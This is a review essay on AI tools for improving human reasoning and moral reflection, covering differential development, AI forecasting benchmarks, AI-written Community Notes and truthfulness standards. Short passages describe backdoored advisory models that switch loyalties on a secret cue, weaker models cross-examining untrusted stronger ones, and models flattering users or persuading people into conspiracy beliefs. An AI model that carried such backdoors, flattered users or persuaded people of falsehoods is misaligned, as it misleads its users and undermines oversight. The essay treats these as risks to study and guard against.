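# AI for epistemics and moral reflection as a priority for the AI transition

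## The argument and where it came from

AI for epistemics is work to make AI systems better at finding and conveying the truth, and to build tools that improve their users' reasoning. Epistemics here means how people and institutions find out what is true and decide what to believe, so it covers peer review, newspapers and intelligence briefings, as well as whether a voter checks a claim. The tools could include AI forecasters, systems that trace a claim to its origin, and advisers that brief a minister before a decision.

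A small group of researchers want AI for epistemics and moral reflection to be developed before more dangerous AI capabilities. They think transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate almost all economically relevant human tasks, could arrive within about a decade. They also take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very rapid once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Governments and companies would face a series of major decisions in that period, some of them hard to reverse. The proposal is an example of differential development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangers they address.

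In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will take over much of the work of research, forecasting and communication.
2. Decisions in this period carry unusually high stakes.
3. Better judgement would prevent many of the worst errors.
4. Early choices about how AI informs people have lasting effects.
5. So work on AI for epistemics now is valuable.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. Someone has to be able to build good tools sooner than the market would, and their users have to end up with more accurate beliefs.

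The least disputed step is that AI will do much of society's epistemic work. In *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, who writes on the transition to transformative AI, gave reasons to expect AI to improve on human analysts as well as replace them. People could be far more confident that an AI system is trying to report the truth than that a person is, although he adds that this will sometimes take significant progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Investigation would become easy enough to produce overwhelming evidence on questions that now stay unclear. Experimenters can also control what an AI system has seen, so they can test it repeatedly on questions whose answers it has never met, which is much harder to do with humans. He also worries about AI persuasion and, more gradually, a loss of incentives for accuracy. Groups have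 so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain influence, but they will need them less if AI makes the decisions that matter.

### Errors that almost nobody wants

The case that better judgement would prevent the worst outcomes comes mainly from Finnveden's later essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. He holds that most of the risk of AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate how likely it is. His own probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. (Beliefs are well calibrated when the things people call 20 per cent likely happen about a fifth of the time.) He argues similarly about human extinction.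 Almost nobody with power wants it, and he strongly suspects that powerful people could stop the few who do.

He gives no starting figure. If it were 10 per cent, more than five of those ten points would come from futures where people would have avoided the takeover had they judged the odds correctly.

This is a personal judgement, not based on a model or survey, and it depends heavily on political assumptions. In a footnote to the essay, Finnveden considers races whose participants see the risk but race anyway, because they think winning is better than losing by about as much as losing is better than takeover. If no important player underestimated the danger, he expects such races only between states, since a government that saw a significant probability of takeover would stop its own companies from racing. He is "decently optimistic" that states would also stop racing each other if everyone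 involved put the probability of takeover at, say, 20 per cent or more.

That condition is demanding, because calibration stops the race only if the calibrated risk is high and rivals converge on it. If the risk is 5 per cent, well-informed rivals might keep racing and run that risk. The estimate also measures the value of accurate beliefs, not of any particular software, so someone could accept it in full and still think that AI tools would do little to produce such beliefs.

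### Judgement in a compressed decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people are more likely to blunder in this period than in others because they expect technology to advance unusually fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, which together give a 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI workers at a given level of ability. If these trends last until AI research effort matches the human total, overall effort then grows at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely. They expect it to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing much faster than fields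 that depend on slow experiments.

To convey what that would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace matters because not everything would speed up. People wouldn't think or learn any faster, and elections would still be held on their usual schedule. They suggest that a closer comparison is a century of technological progress at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day.

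The thought experiment illustrates why speed would hurt decisions. That speed depends on the growth trends continuing, and they could run into limits on power, chips or data.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "epistemic disruption" for the effects, good and bad, that advanced AI would have on individual and collective reasoning during such a decade. The benefits they list are automatic checking of facts and arguments, forecasts better than those of the best humans, and advice on policy and even ethics. The dangers include targeted persuasion that is easy to produce, and ideologies that spread because AI has tuned them to spread. A less obvious danger is that people who know a machine can argue fluently for anything may stop listening to arguments, even sound ones. Propaganda could therefore ruin the good uses of AI advice even if it persuaded no one. Institutions might also ignore an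 important new truth that AI discovers. On balance, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the effect to be positive, partly because they assume that users in an open market will prefer honest models.

### Advisers that rivals could both believe

Much of the optimistic part of this argument comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Finnveden credits with many of the ideas in both of his essays. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Shulman explained his view on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers aimed at global problems. Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2024) published the interview as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*.

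Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. Local officials in Wuhan had reasons to play down the first reports. An honest AI adviser that their superiors also trusted would have told them to pass the news up, and would have protected them when they did. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its own test while preventing others from testing. An adviser could have shown the president how the delay would affect his chances of re-election, and where to intervene. Governments spent far too little on early vaccine production because officials feared being blamed for buying a vaccine that failed. Shulman argues that if every voter can look up the adviser's best estimate, ignoring it becomes the greater risk to an official's career.

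This example is told in hindsight, with an adviser that happens to be right. It also depends little on new knowledge. Shulman says that specialists already expected a large pandemic and had named coronaviruses as a likely cause. That knowledge did not reach people with the power and the motive to act on it. So the example is good support for the value of *trusted* advice, but rather weaker support for the value of cleverer advice.

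Wiblin put the sceptic's objections to Shulman: some social questions may be unknowable without experiments that nobody can run, people distrust sources with excellent records, and politics is a contest in which the opposition could ask its own adviser how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that some forecasters do reliably better than others, so forecasting is a skill. He added that leaders can act on advice they trust without converting the public first, and that if even 5 per cent of voters switched sides because of honest AI assessments, the political effect would be enormous. He had less to offer on deliberate sabotage, where he relied on the public being horrified by it and on AI making it easier to see who was to blame.

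To show how rivals could come to trust the same answers, Shulman imagines computer scientists of the left and of the right each training a model purely to predict the world accurately. Each team then uses interpretability techniques, which read what goes on inside a neural network, to find what its model represents as true, and takes its answers from there. If the techniques work, the answers match whoever trained the models, much as scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. A bystander who understands none of the technical work can still see that the answers match. The proposal requires techniques good enough to distinguish what a model represents as true from what it outputs. It also requires the models to be truly independent, since two models trained on the same flawed records could make the same mistake.

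Shulman thinks this problem is fairly easy once the technology is mature and anyone can train their own adviser. It is harder early on, when one company or country is well ahead and won't hand over its model because the model gives it bargaining power. Even a model that changes hands may contain a backdoor, a hidden disposition to switch loyalties on a secret cue, and nobody can yet rule that out with confidence. He suggests having people whom each faction trusts help build and audit the models. He also suggests using a weaker but trusted model to cross-examine a stronger, untrusted one, on the principle that checking an argument is easier than finding it. He says this might close some of the gap on some critical questions.

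His best guess is still that AI will, on balance, greatly improve public understanding. He worries most about regimes and believers who would use AI to make their present convictions permanent.

### The case against waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left to later, more capable AI. There is little point, for example, in searching by hand for drugs that an AI system will find in an afternoon. But they think waiting fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could help with it. AI able to damage a society's collective reasoning may well come before AI able to control the damage. Other preparations have to start early. Officials serve terms of several years and need time to learn what they are dealing with, and procurement and privacy rules can keep the best models out of government offices when they are needed. During an intelligence explosion, getting good advice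 even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

Shulman makes the same point. He doubts that excellent forecasting and social science will be ready, and trusted, when people make the early decisions about AI, though he is sure that an advanced society will eventually be capable of both, just as it will have the germ theory of disease.

Finnveden also argues that the quality of a society's epistemics may be path-dependent, so that early differences persist. He considers his arguments for this plausible but less solid than his case for the topic's importance.

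The first argument is that judgement creates feedback loops. People often choose the truth when someone puts the choice to them clearly, but a person or a society with poor enough judgement can't tell which methods lead to the truth, and so doesn't adopt them. Good judgement helps people choose better methods, which improve their judgement further.

There is also a veil of ignorance, because nobody yet knows which side of most controversies a strong AI method will favour. People who sincerely hold their views should expect the method to prove them right, so they may agree in advance to give it weight. Once it has contradicted them, they have a reason to call it unreliable. Finnveden notes an exception for people who already distrust a similar method on some topic, who will anticipate the verdict and refuse from the start.

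His most practical point is about early investment. He can imagine AI companies working steadily to make their systems good forecasters and strategic analysts and sharing the results with other institutions, but he can also imagine them spending nearly everything on technical research and development. He admits that this may only reflect his own ignorance. He also doubts that neglect would permanently rule out epistemic uses, because sufficiently capable general systems would be easy to adapt to them. But neglect would delay those uses, and the delay could come just when transformative AI first appears.

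In the earlier post he adds that trust takes years to build, so an institution that people should rely on later needs to start its track record now. But an early lead helps a bad tool as much as a good one. This could lead to trust lock-in, where people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because of its early lead and its own recommendations.

Forethought made the feedback loop central to its case in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026). Its positive historical examples are the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, and its negative example is cults that make members cut off relatives who ask questions. It then describes two loops specific to AI. First, what models write today becomes training data for later models, so both errors and accuracy can carry over. Second, the behaviour of early systems affects what users expect, which shapes what companies can sell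 them next. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also describes the training-data loop, but as something that could emerge, and does not measure its strength.

Forethought lists considerable forces that push the other way. Keeping a society well informed takes constant effort, which people relax when things are going well. Deception requires accomplices and creates more opponents as it gets worse. People also adapt, so liars grow subtler when checking improves, and the public finds new ways to check when lying spreads. A society can only become so well informed, because some things can't be predicted. There is also a limit to how far it can be misled, because people aren't infinitely suggestible and can often fall back on ground truth, an independent check on whether an answer is right.

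It replies that AI weakens these checks. Automated labour makes it easier to keep pursuing one course without willing helpers, and AI changes people's surroundings faster than they can adapt.

This reply is plausible but not yet established. Forethought doesn't measure how fast the change or the adaptation happens, and says in a footnote that it hasn't explored the area deeply. The reply also depends on people doing the adapting, but much of what Forethought wants to build is automated defence. Forethought sketches two plausible outcomes. In one, described in the same footnote, people switch on AI tools that trace where claims come from. Politicians respond with subtler language, but the public still ends up much better off because provenance is hard to fake. In the other, people drift into closed AI filter bubbles while institutions and regulators react too slowly.

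The historical examples also support the argument less than they seem to. Shulman, who also discusses the Scientific Revolution, expects that if something had prevented it, it would eventually have happened by another route. Finnveden likewise expects neglect to cause delay. The argument can still hold if neither good nor bad epistemics last forever, because it only requires a period of bad epistemics to overlap with decisions that people can't undo.

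*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* (2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong under the name Ben, suggests that honest and competent AI advisers would recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous and advise against it, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning. Ben calls this a "fake story" and names ways it could fail. Developers could train such worries out of their models, the models could flatter their users instead of warning them, or different groups could listen to different models and race anyway. In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, argued that AI does best where data and feedback are plentiful, and that strategy and philosophy have little of either. Wei Dai asked whether anyone could improve AI judgement in those fields without making AI more capable in general, and if not, what would stop that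 from happening before alignment research is ready. Ben replied that it would take a change in how AI learns, heavy spending on data and feedback about good fuzzy reasoning, or elaborate scaffolding around existing models, but had no ready examples of what the data would look like.

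## Building helpful tools sooner than they would otherwise arrive

Wei Dai asked whether anyone can improve AI judgement without making AI more capable in general. The answer matters because differential development depends on the gap between when AI judgement improves and when general capabilities arrive, and work that speeds up both equally doesn't narrow that gap.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose AI that can run mass persuasion campaigns arrives in month 12, and a tool for detecting them would arrive by default in month 15. That leaves people unprotected for three months. Extra work brings the tool forward by *s* months, but it also brings the danger forward by *d* months, because some of what the builders learn helps everyone who works on AI. The unprotected period is then

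(15 − *s*) − (12 − *d*) = 3 + *d* − *s* months.

The tool comes first only if *s* is greater than 3 + *d*. A smaller gain can still help. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, the unprotected period shrinks from three months to one and a half. If *d* is larger than *s*, the work has done harm. "Arrives" has to mean that people are using the tool, since a prototype doesn't protect anyone. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that an earlier danger gives people less time to prepare in every other way.

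### Understanding and building

*s* can exceed *d* by much only if the helpful abilities are partly separable from the dangerous ones. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden distinguishes AI for "understanding" (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) from AI for "building" (coding, AI research, biological research, robotics). He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for understanding to get ahead of building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

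He gives four reasons why building and understanding might advance separately. Building usually has better feedback, since a program either runs or fails. Precise mathematical models are easier to make for building, and more useful. Technology is also more modular, whereas understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields. Understanding is also more political, so more of the effort goes into correcting for bias. All four reasons have exceptions, but he thinks they hold often enough for different methods to suit the two kinds of work. His main candidate for a method that favours understanding is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI on tasks they couldn't check alone.

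These reasons show that the methods differ, but not that progress in understanding would stay confined to that area. An AI company could, for example, use better strategic judgement to choose its next experiments. Forecasting is also an awkward first example of understanding, because forecasters get unusually good feedback.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes four practical ways to make a chosen application arrive sooner. It covers tools for coordination and safety research as well as epistemic tools.

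- **Data and evaluation.** Developers improve what they can measure. Someone who wants AI that helps people avoid big mistakes could collect a dataset of known mistakes, and someone who wants automated negotiators could write a benchmark for them.
- **Scaffolding.** This is the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools. The next model may make a scaffold obsolete, but building it can still be worthwhile if the months it gains fall in a critical period.
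- **Compute allocation.** As AI takes over research, progress on an application will depend on how much computing power someone gives it. Forethought therefore wants company leaders and governments to back the important applications.
- **Adoption.** Better interfaces, privacy protection and a trusted name can matter more than the model.

Forethought expects that products with an obvious market can be built only weeks or months sooner than they otherwise would be. It thinks a gain of many months or even years may be possible for products that are harder to sell or to imagine, though both estimates are guesses.

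Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed something similar in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or differential. One branch of it, information defence, is very close to AI for epistemics. It includes prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X that publishes a correction when users who usually disagree rate it helpful. Buterin and Finnveden differ over who should hold the tools. Buterin distrusts plans that put a central body in charge, while Finnveden wants epistemic teams inside the leading AI companies, which will have the best models and will make some of the most important decisions.

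### Would companies build the tools anyway?

AI companies already spend billions on making models reason well, and traders will pay for good forecasts, so many of these tools might arrive without help. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career profile for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) accepts part of this objection. But she argues against waiting, and adds that even a project overtaken by a competitor can attract investment and knowledge that bring the next one forward. Also, the market will pay for forecasts of share prices, but much less for forecasts of other things or for help with ethics.

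To show that products lag behind what is technically possible, she points out that the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, while the vaccines came in late 2020. Most of that gap is irrelevant, because COVID-19 did not appear until 2019. The relevant delay is the year or so after that, which still did a great deal of harm.

Finnveden takes the objection further and proposes two filters for choosing projects. The first is to avoid problems that more computing power will solve. He has in mind the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods which exploit more computation have tended to overtake methods built on human knowledge. The second is to avoid work that industry already has huge incentives to pursue, such as building better agents or training on synthetic data.

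One project he thinks passes both is getting AI systems to write large numbers of forecasting questions and then settle them once the events happen. Another is running experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Those experiments can't be postponed, because people are hard to test on questions about the past when they may already know the answers.

The other big objection is that the work would speed up dangerous AI, the *d* in the example. Qureshi acknowledges that good forecasting might make AI better at planning, and that AI that plans well could disempower people. She replies that any added hype is tiny compared with the billions already going into AI, that builders can choose safer products such as fact-checkers, and that some acceleration could be worth it. She adds that anyone can start building a tool, whereas slowing AI down requires agreement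 from officials or companies.

The reply about scale works for a small company that puts an interface on an existing model, but less well for research that succeeds in teaching models good judgement where feedback is poor, since every AI company would want to copy that. Finnveden's first filter favours methods that improve with more computation, which steers people towards such research. So the projects most likely to last may also be the ones with the largest *d*.

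Ought, a non-profit research lab, for example, began with factored cognition, the idea of answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each simple enough to answer without knowing the rest. Its early experiments used human workers, who were later replaced by language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought wrote programs that split up questions about scientific papers, then looked for the steps that failed and refined them. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent on a set of questions about language-processing papers.

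Ought had meanwhile built Elicit, an assistant that finds papers and extracts their results, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Breaking tasks into steps helped the models of the time, but people designed those steps by hand. According to the bitter lesson, such hand-designed methods tend to lose to general ones that use more compute, and OpenAI and Google now offer general research tools. Finnveden also considers automating highly structured literature reviews too narrow a goal, because someone could do it perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking much.

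### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting is the best place to check these claims, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. An AI forecaster is usually a general model inside a scaffold. For example, the system made by the company Cassi writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent information and filters out anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

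For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events) gave 5 to 10 per cent. The forecasts agree, but nobody will know how accurate they are until 2040.

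A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Past events would be convenient for testing AI if the answers didn't tend to leak. The outcome may be in a model's training data. Even if it isn't, the articles the model finds may include later edits that reveal it. Finnveden describes one team that dealt with this by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut their system off from most of the web. He would also like developers to try training models on data in chronological order, so that researchers could test a model trained only on data up to a given year.

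ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. A new round starts every two weeks. Half of a system's score comes from questions that software generates from data series such as share prices. The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

When *ForecastBench* (2024) appeared, expert forecasters beat the best language model. They were still ahead on the platform questions in spring 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. That is roughly the difference between always assigning the correct outcome a probability of 80 per cent and always assigning it 76 per cent.

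By July the gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on platform questions. On the whole benchmark, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure was 14 to 16 per cent, so a real human lead is more plausible in those cases.

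Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main criticism is fair. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The Institute itself says its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

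Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices, which they are given for the platform questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked every ForecastBench entrant with enough settled questions and found that none had demonstrably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than that both stay near an accurate market price.

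The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with fresh human forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, it gave 173 bots 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters (its "Pros") answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared them as a team with the Pros. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

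The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score as −0.26, which is far too small a gap to show that the Pros were better. The best individual humans still lead, as four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

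Ordinary forecasters have fallen further behind. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public dropped from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in about a year. Bots were also close to the accuracy of the Metaculus community's combined forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competitors, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

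AI is therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but it hasn't clearly passed them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will never beat the best humans by much at geopolitical forecasting, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The results so far are consistent with their prediction.

### Where the progress came from

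Metaculus also enters its own bots, which run many general models on one simple prompt that has barely changed since 2024. One won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, as builders who specialised in forecasting had pulled ahead with bots that still ran on general models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided the builder picks the right model. Several people in the field told Alexander that this estimate is now too low.

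So dedicated work can bring an ability forward by more than the three months in the invented example. But much of the money behind such work has come from finance, as the market objection would lead one to expect. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and FutureSearch says that it is beating the stock market. A small counterexample is that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had earlier paid FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests. That fits Qureshi's idea that early projects help later ones, though nobody knows how much difference the grant made.

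Matching superforecasters may also be too low a standard for these decisions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were at $100 billion in July. A government relying on an adviser only as accurate as the superforecasters would have expected more time to prepare than it had.

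AI systems may not share this error, but the tournaments can't rule out that they do. When Alexander asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, FutureSearch answered 1 per cent and Preseen 2.2 per cent. He gave these answers little weight because he thinks the systems haven't yet shown they can handle such questions. Finnveden expects there to be no ground truth to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. He suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument work, then applying those lessons to longer forecasts, which assumes that the same kinds of argument still work over periods as long as ten years.

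### How many people should work on this

Forethought argued in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already be focusing on AI tools of this kind, and that more than half might do so later. Qureshi recommends that a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people work on them, because the field is immature, has few jobs, and includes projects that would achieve nothing or do harm. The Future of Life Foundation ran a twelve-week fellowship in 2025 to help people start projects in the field.

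The two figures may be closer than they look, since 30 per cent of a thousand-person field is 300 people. They also aren't independent, because Qureshi's profile draws heavily on Forethought's article. The main disagreement is about how confidently to recommend the work to people without an unusual talent for it.

The work needed to build these tools sooner is changing. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from 2026, says that model quality was the main constraint two years earlier, but that a lack of development effort now holds back several tools that today's models could support. Once AI does most of the development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build such tools quickly. Forethought expects the constraints to become computing power, people's trust in the tools, and ground truth.

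That would leave less for small teams of programmers to do. Forethought wants people to persuade governments, large funders and AI companies to pay for the computing power, and to start collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as records of how researchers discuss their work. It thinks forecasting will be one of the easier cases, because people can check forecasts against outcomes and a public track record can earn their trust. Conceptual research is much harder. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them, so training a model on their approval could easily make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

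## Whether AI advice makes people's beliefs more accurate

Accurate AI advice helps only if it makes people's beliefs more accurate. People may ignore a reliable system or trust one that misleads them. One way to make trust safer is to hold AI systems to a standard for what they assert. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a standard before chatbots were in wide use.

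Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful system states only what is true, or very nearly so. An honest system can therefore mislead people if its beliefs are false. Evans and colleagues would enforce truthfulness, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world without first working out what, if anything, an AI system believes. An honesty rule would also leave a loophole. Suppose a company sells more when its shopping assistant praises a faulty product. Training that rewards both sales and honesty could produce an assistant that believes the product is good, and no lie detector would catch its false praise.

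No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2021, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A system that did so today would be negligent, but one that repeated a forged statistic that every expert had believed would not be. The standard would become stricter as AI improves. It doesn't cover true statements chosen to mislead. However, users could ask the system whether a trusted third party would call its last answer misleading, and the standard would apply to the reply.

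Evans and colleagues suggest creating adjudication bodies to rule on disputed statements and certification bodies to assess whole systems. They warn that these bodies could become censors. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, later judges could follow their precedents, and AI judges that had passed the early tests could repeat the same errors. To limit this risk, they would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, and would base rulings on evidence instead of precedent. They also speculate that several bodies would be safer than one, but concede that this gives interest groups more bodies to capture. Beth Barnes is less hopeful. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she expects that it will be hard to avoid locking in people's existing biases, even with careful efforts to ensure truthfulness.

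### Notes that readers judge

Another approach relies on readers' judgments of what is helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "community notes for everything", which would extend X's Community Notes to the rest of the internet. An AI system would decide whether a passage needs context, write a short note and link it to a longer report with sources. A classifier would predict whether a large majority of readers would find the note helpful, and the browser would show the notes that passed. Readers' actual reactions would be used to check the classifier's predictions. Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length passage, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. It expects gaining adoption and trust to be harder than building the technology.

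X has run part of this scheme since September 2025, when it first let AI systems propose notes. People and AI systems both write notes, but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had their own AI writer submit notes on X for three months, then compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. However, X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been published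 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all favoured the AI notes over human-written ones on average, though the advantage shrank towards the political extremes, especially on the right. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but they were also more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. Among people who found a note at least partly unhelpful, about the same share called it incorrect whether an AI system or a person had written it (24 and 23 per cent). So the AI's advantage was in sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters thought it made fewer mistakes.

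Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that an AI writer built by X's own team produced 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, while its notes received 22 per cent of the ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI systems and 30 per cent only from people, so AI systems and people each cover posts that the other misses.

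This is good evidence that AI can supply more notes that people of different politics accept. It is weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because both teams measured ratings. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97 per cent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI systems wrote any. X's AI writer also learns from past ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to be accepted, so it could learn a mistake that most raters share. Forethought's version would show some notes before anyone had rated them, which would weaken the only human check that X has kept.

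Another of Forethought's sketches, "epistemic virtue evals", would test the AI systems. In a flip test, an evaluator describes the same safety complaint twice, once against the model's developer and once against a rival, and compares the model's verdicts. A similar test detects flattery by changing the opinion the user seems to hold. Other tests score the model's probabilities against outcomes, or check every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer. Forethought would publish the results as league tables. It doubts that most people would look at them, and relies on journalists to report the results and on developers to improve their models on what the tests measure.

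A model could do well on all of these and still leave people worse informed. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests a more direct test, in which people answer questions on a topic after discussing related matters with an AI system. If they do systematically worse than others, the system may be misleading them.

### Changing minds in the right direction

Finnveden wants AI to be good at "asymmetric persuasion", meaning that it is much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. An invented example shows why the difference between the two matters more than persuasive power itself. Of 200 people, 100 are right about some question. An adviser talks to them all, corrects 30 per cent of those who are wrong and misleads 5 per cent of those who are right. That leaves

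100 + 30 − 5 = 125 people who are right.

Now suppose that half the people talk to a persuader who argues for the truth, and the other half to one who argues for the falsehood. Each half contains 50 people whom its persuader could change, and each persuader changes 30 per cent of them. The result is

100 + 15 − 15 = 100.

About as many people changed their minds (30, compared with 35 for the good adviser), but their beliefs were no more accurate overall. If 180 of the 200 had been right to begin with, even the good adviser would have corrected six people and misled nine, so an adviser that helps on contested questions can do harm on questions that most people already get right.

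*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can correct people. The 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Most then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Belief changed far less in a control group that chatted about something else. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 99 per cent true and none false.

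In that experiment, though, the researchers had told the model which side to take. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion for and against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about one. GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did much the same. This is close to the second half of the invented example. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. A corrective conversation also undid the false beliefs the model had created. A truthfulness standard like the one Evans and colleagues proposed could therefore give accurate claims some of the advantage over false ones that persuasive skill alone does not.

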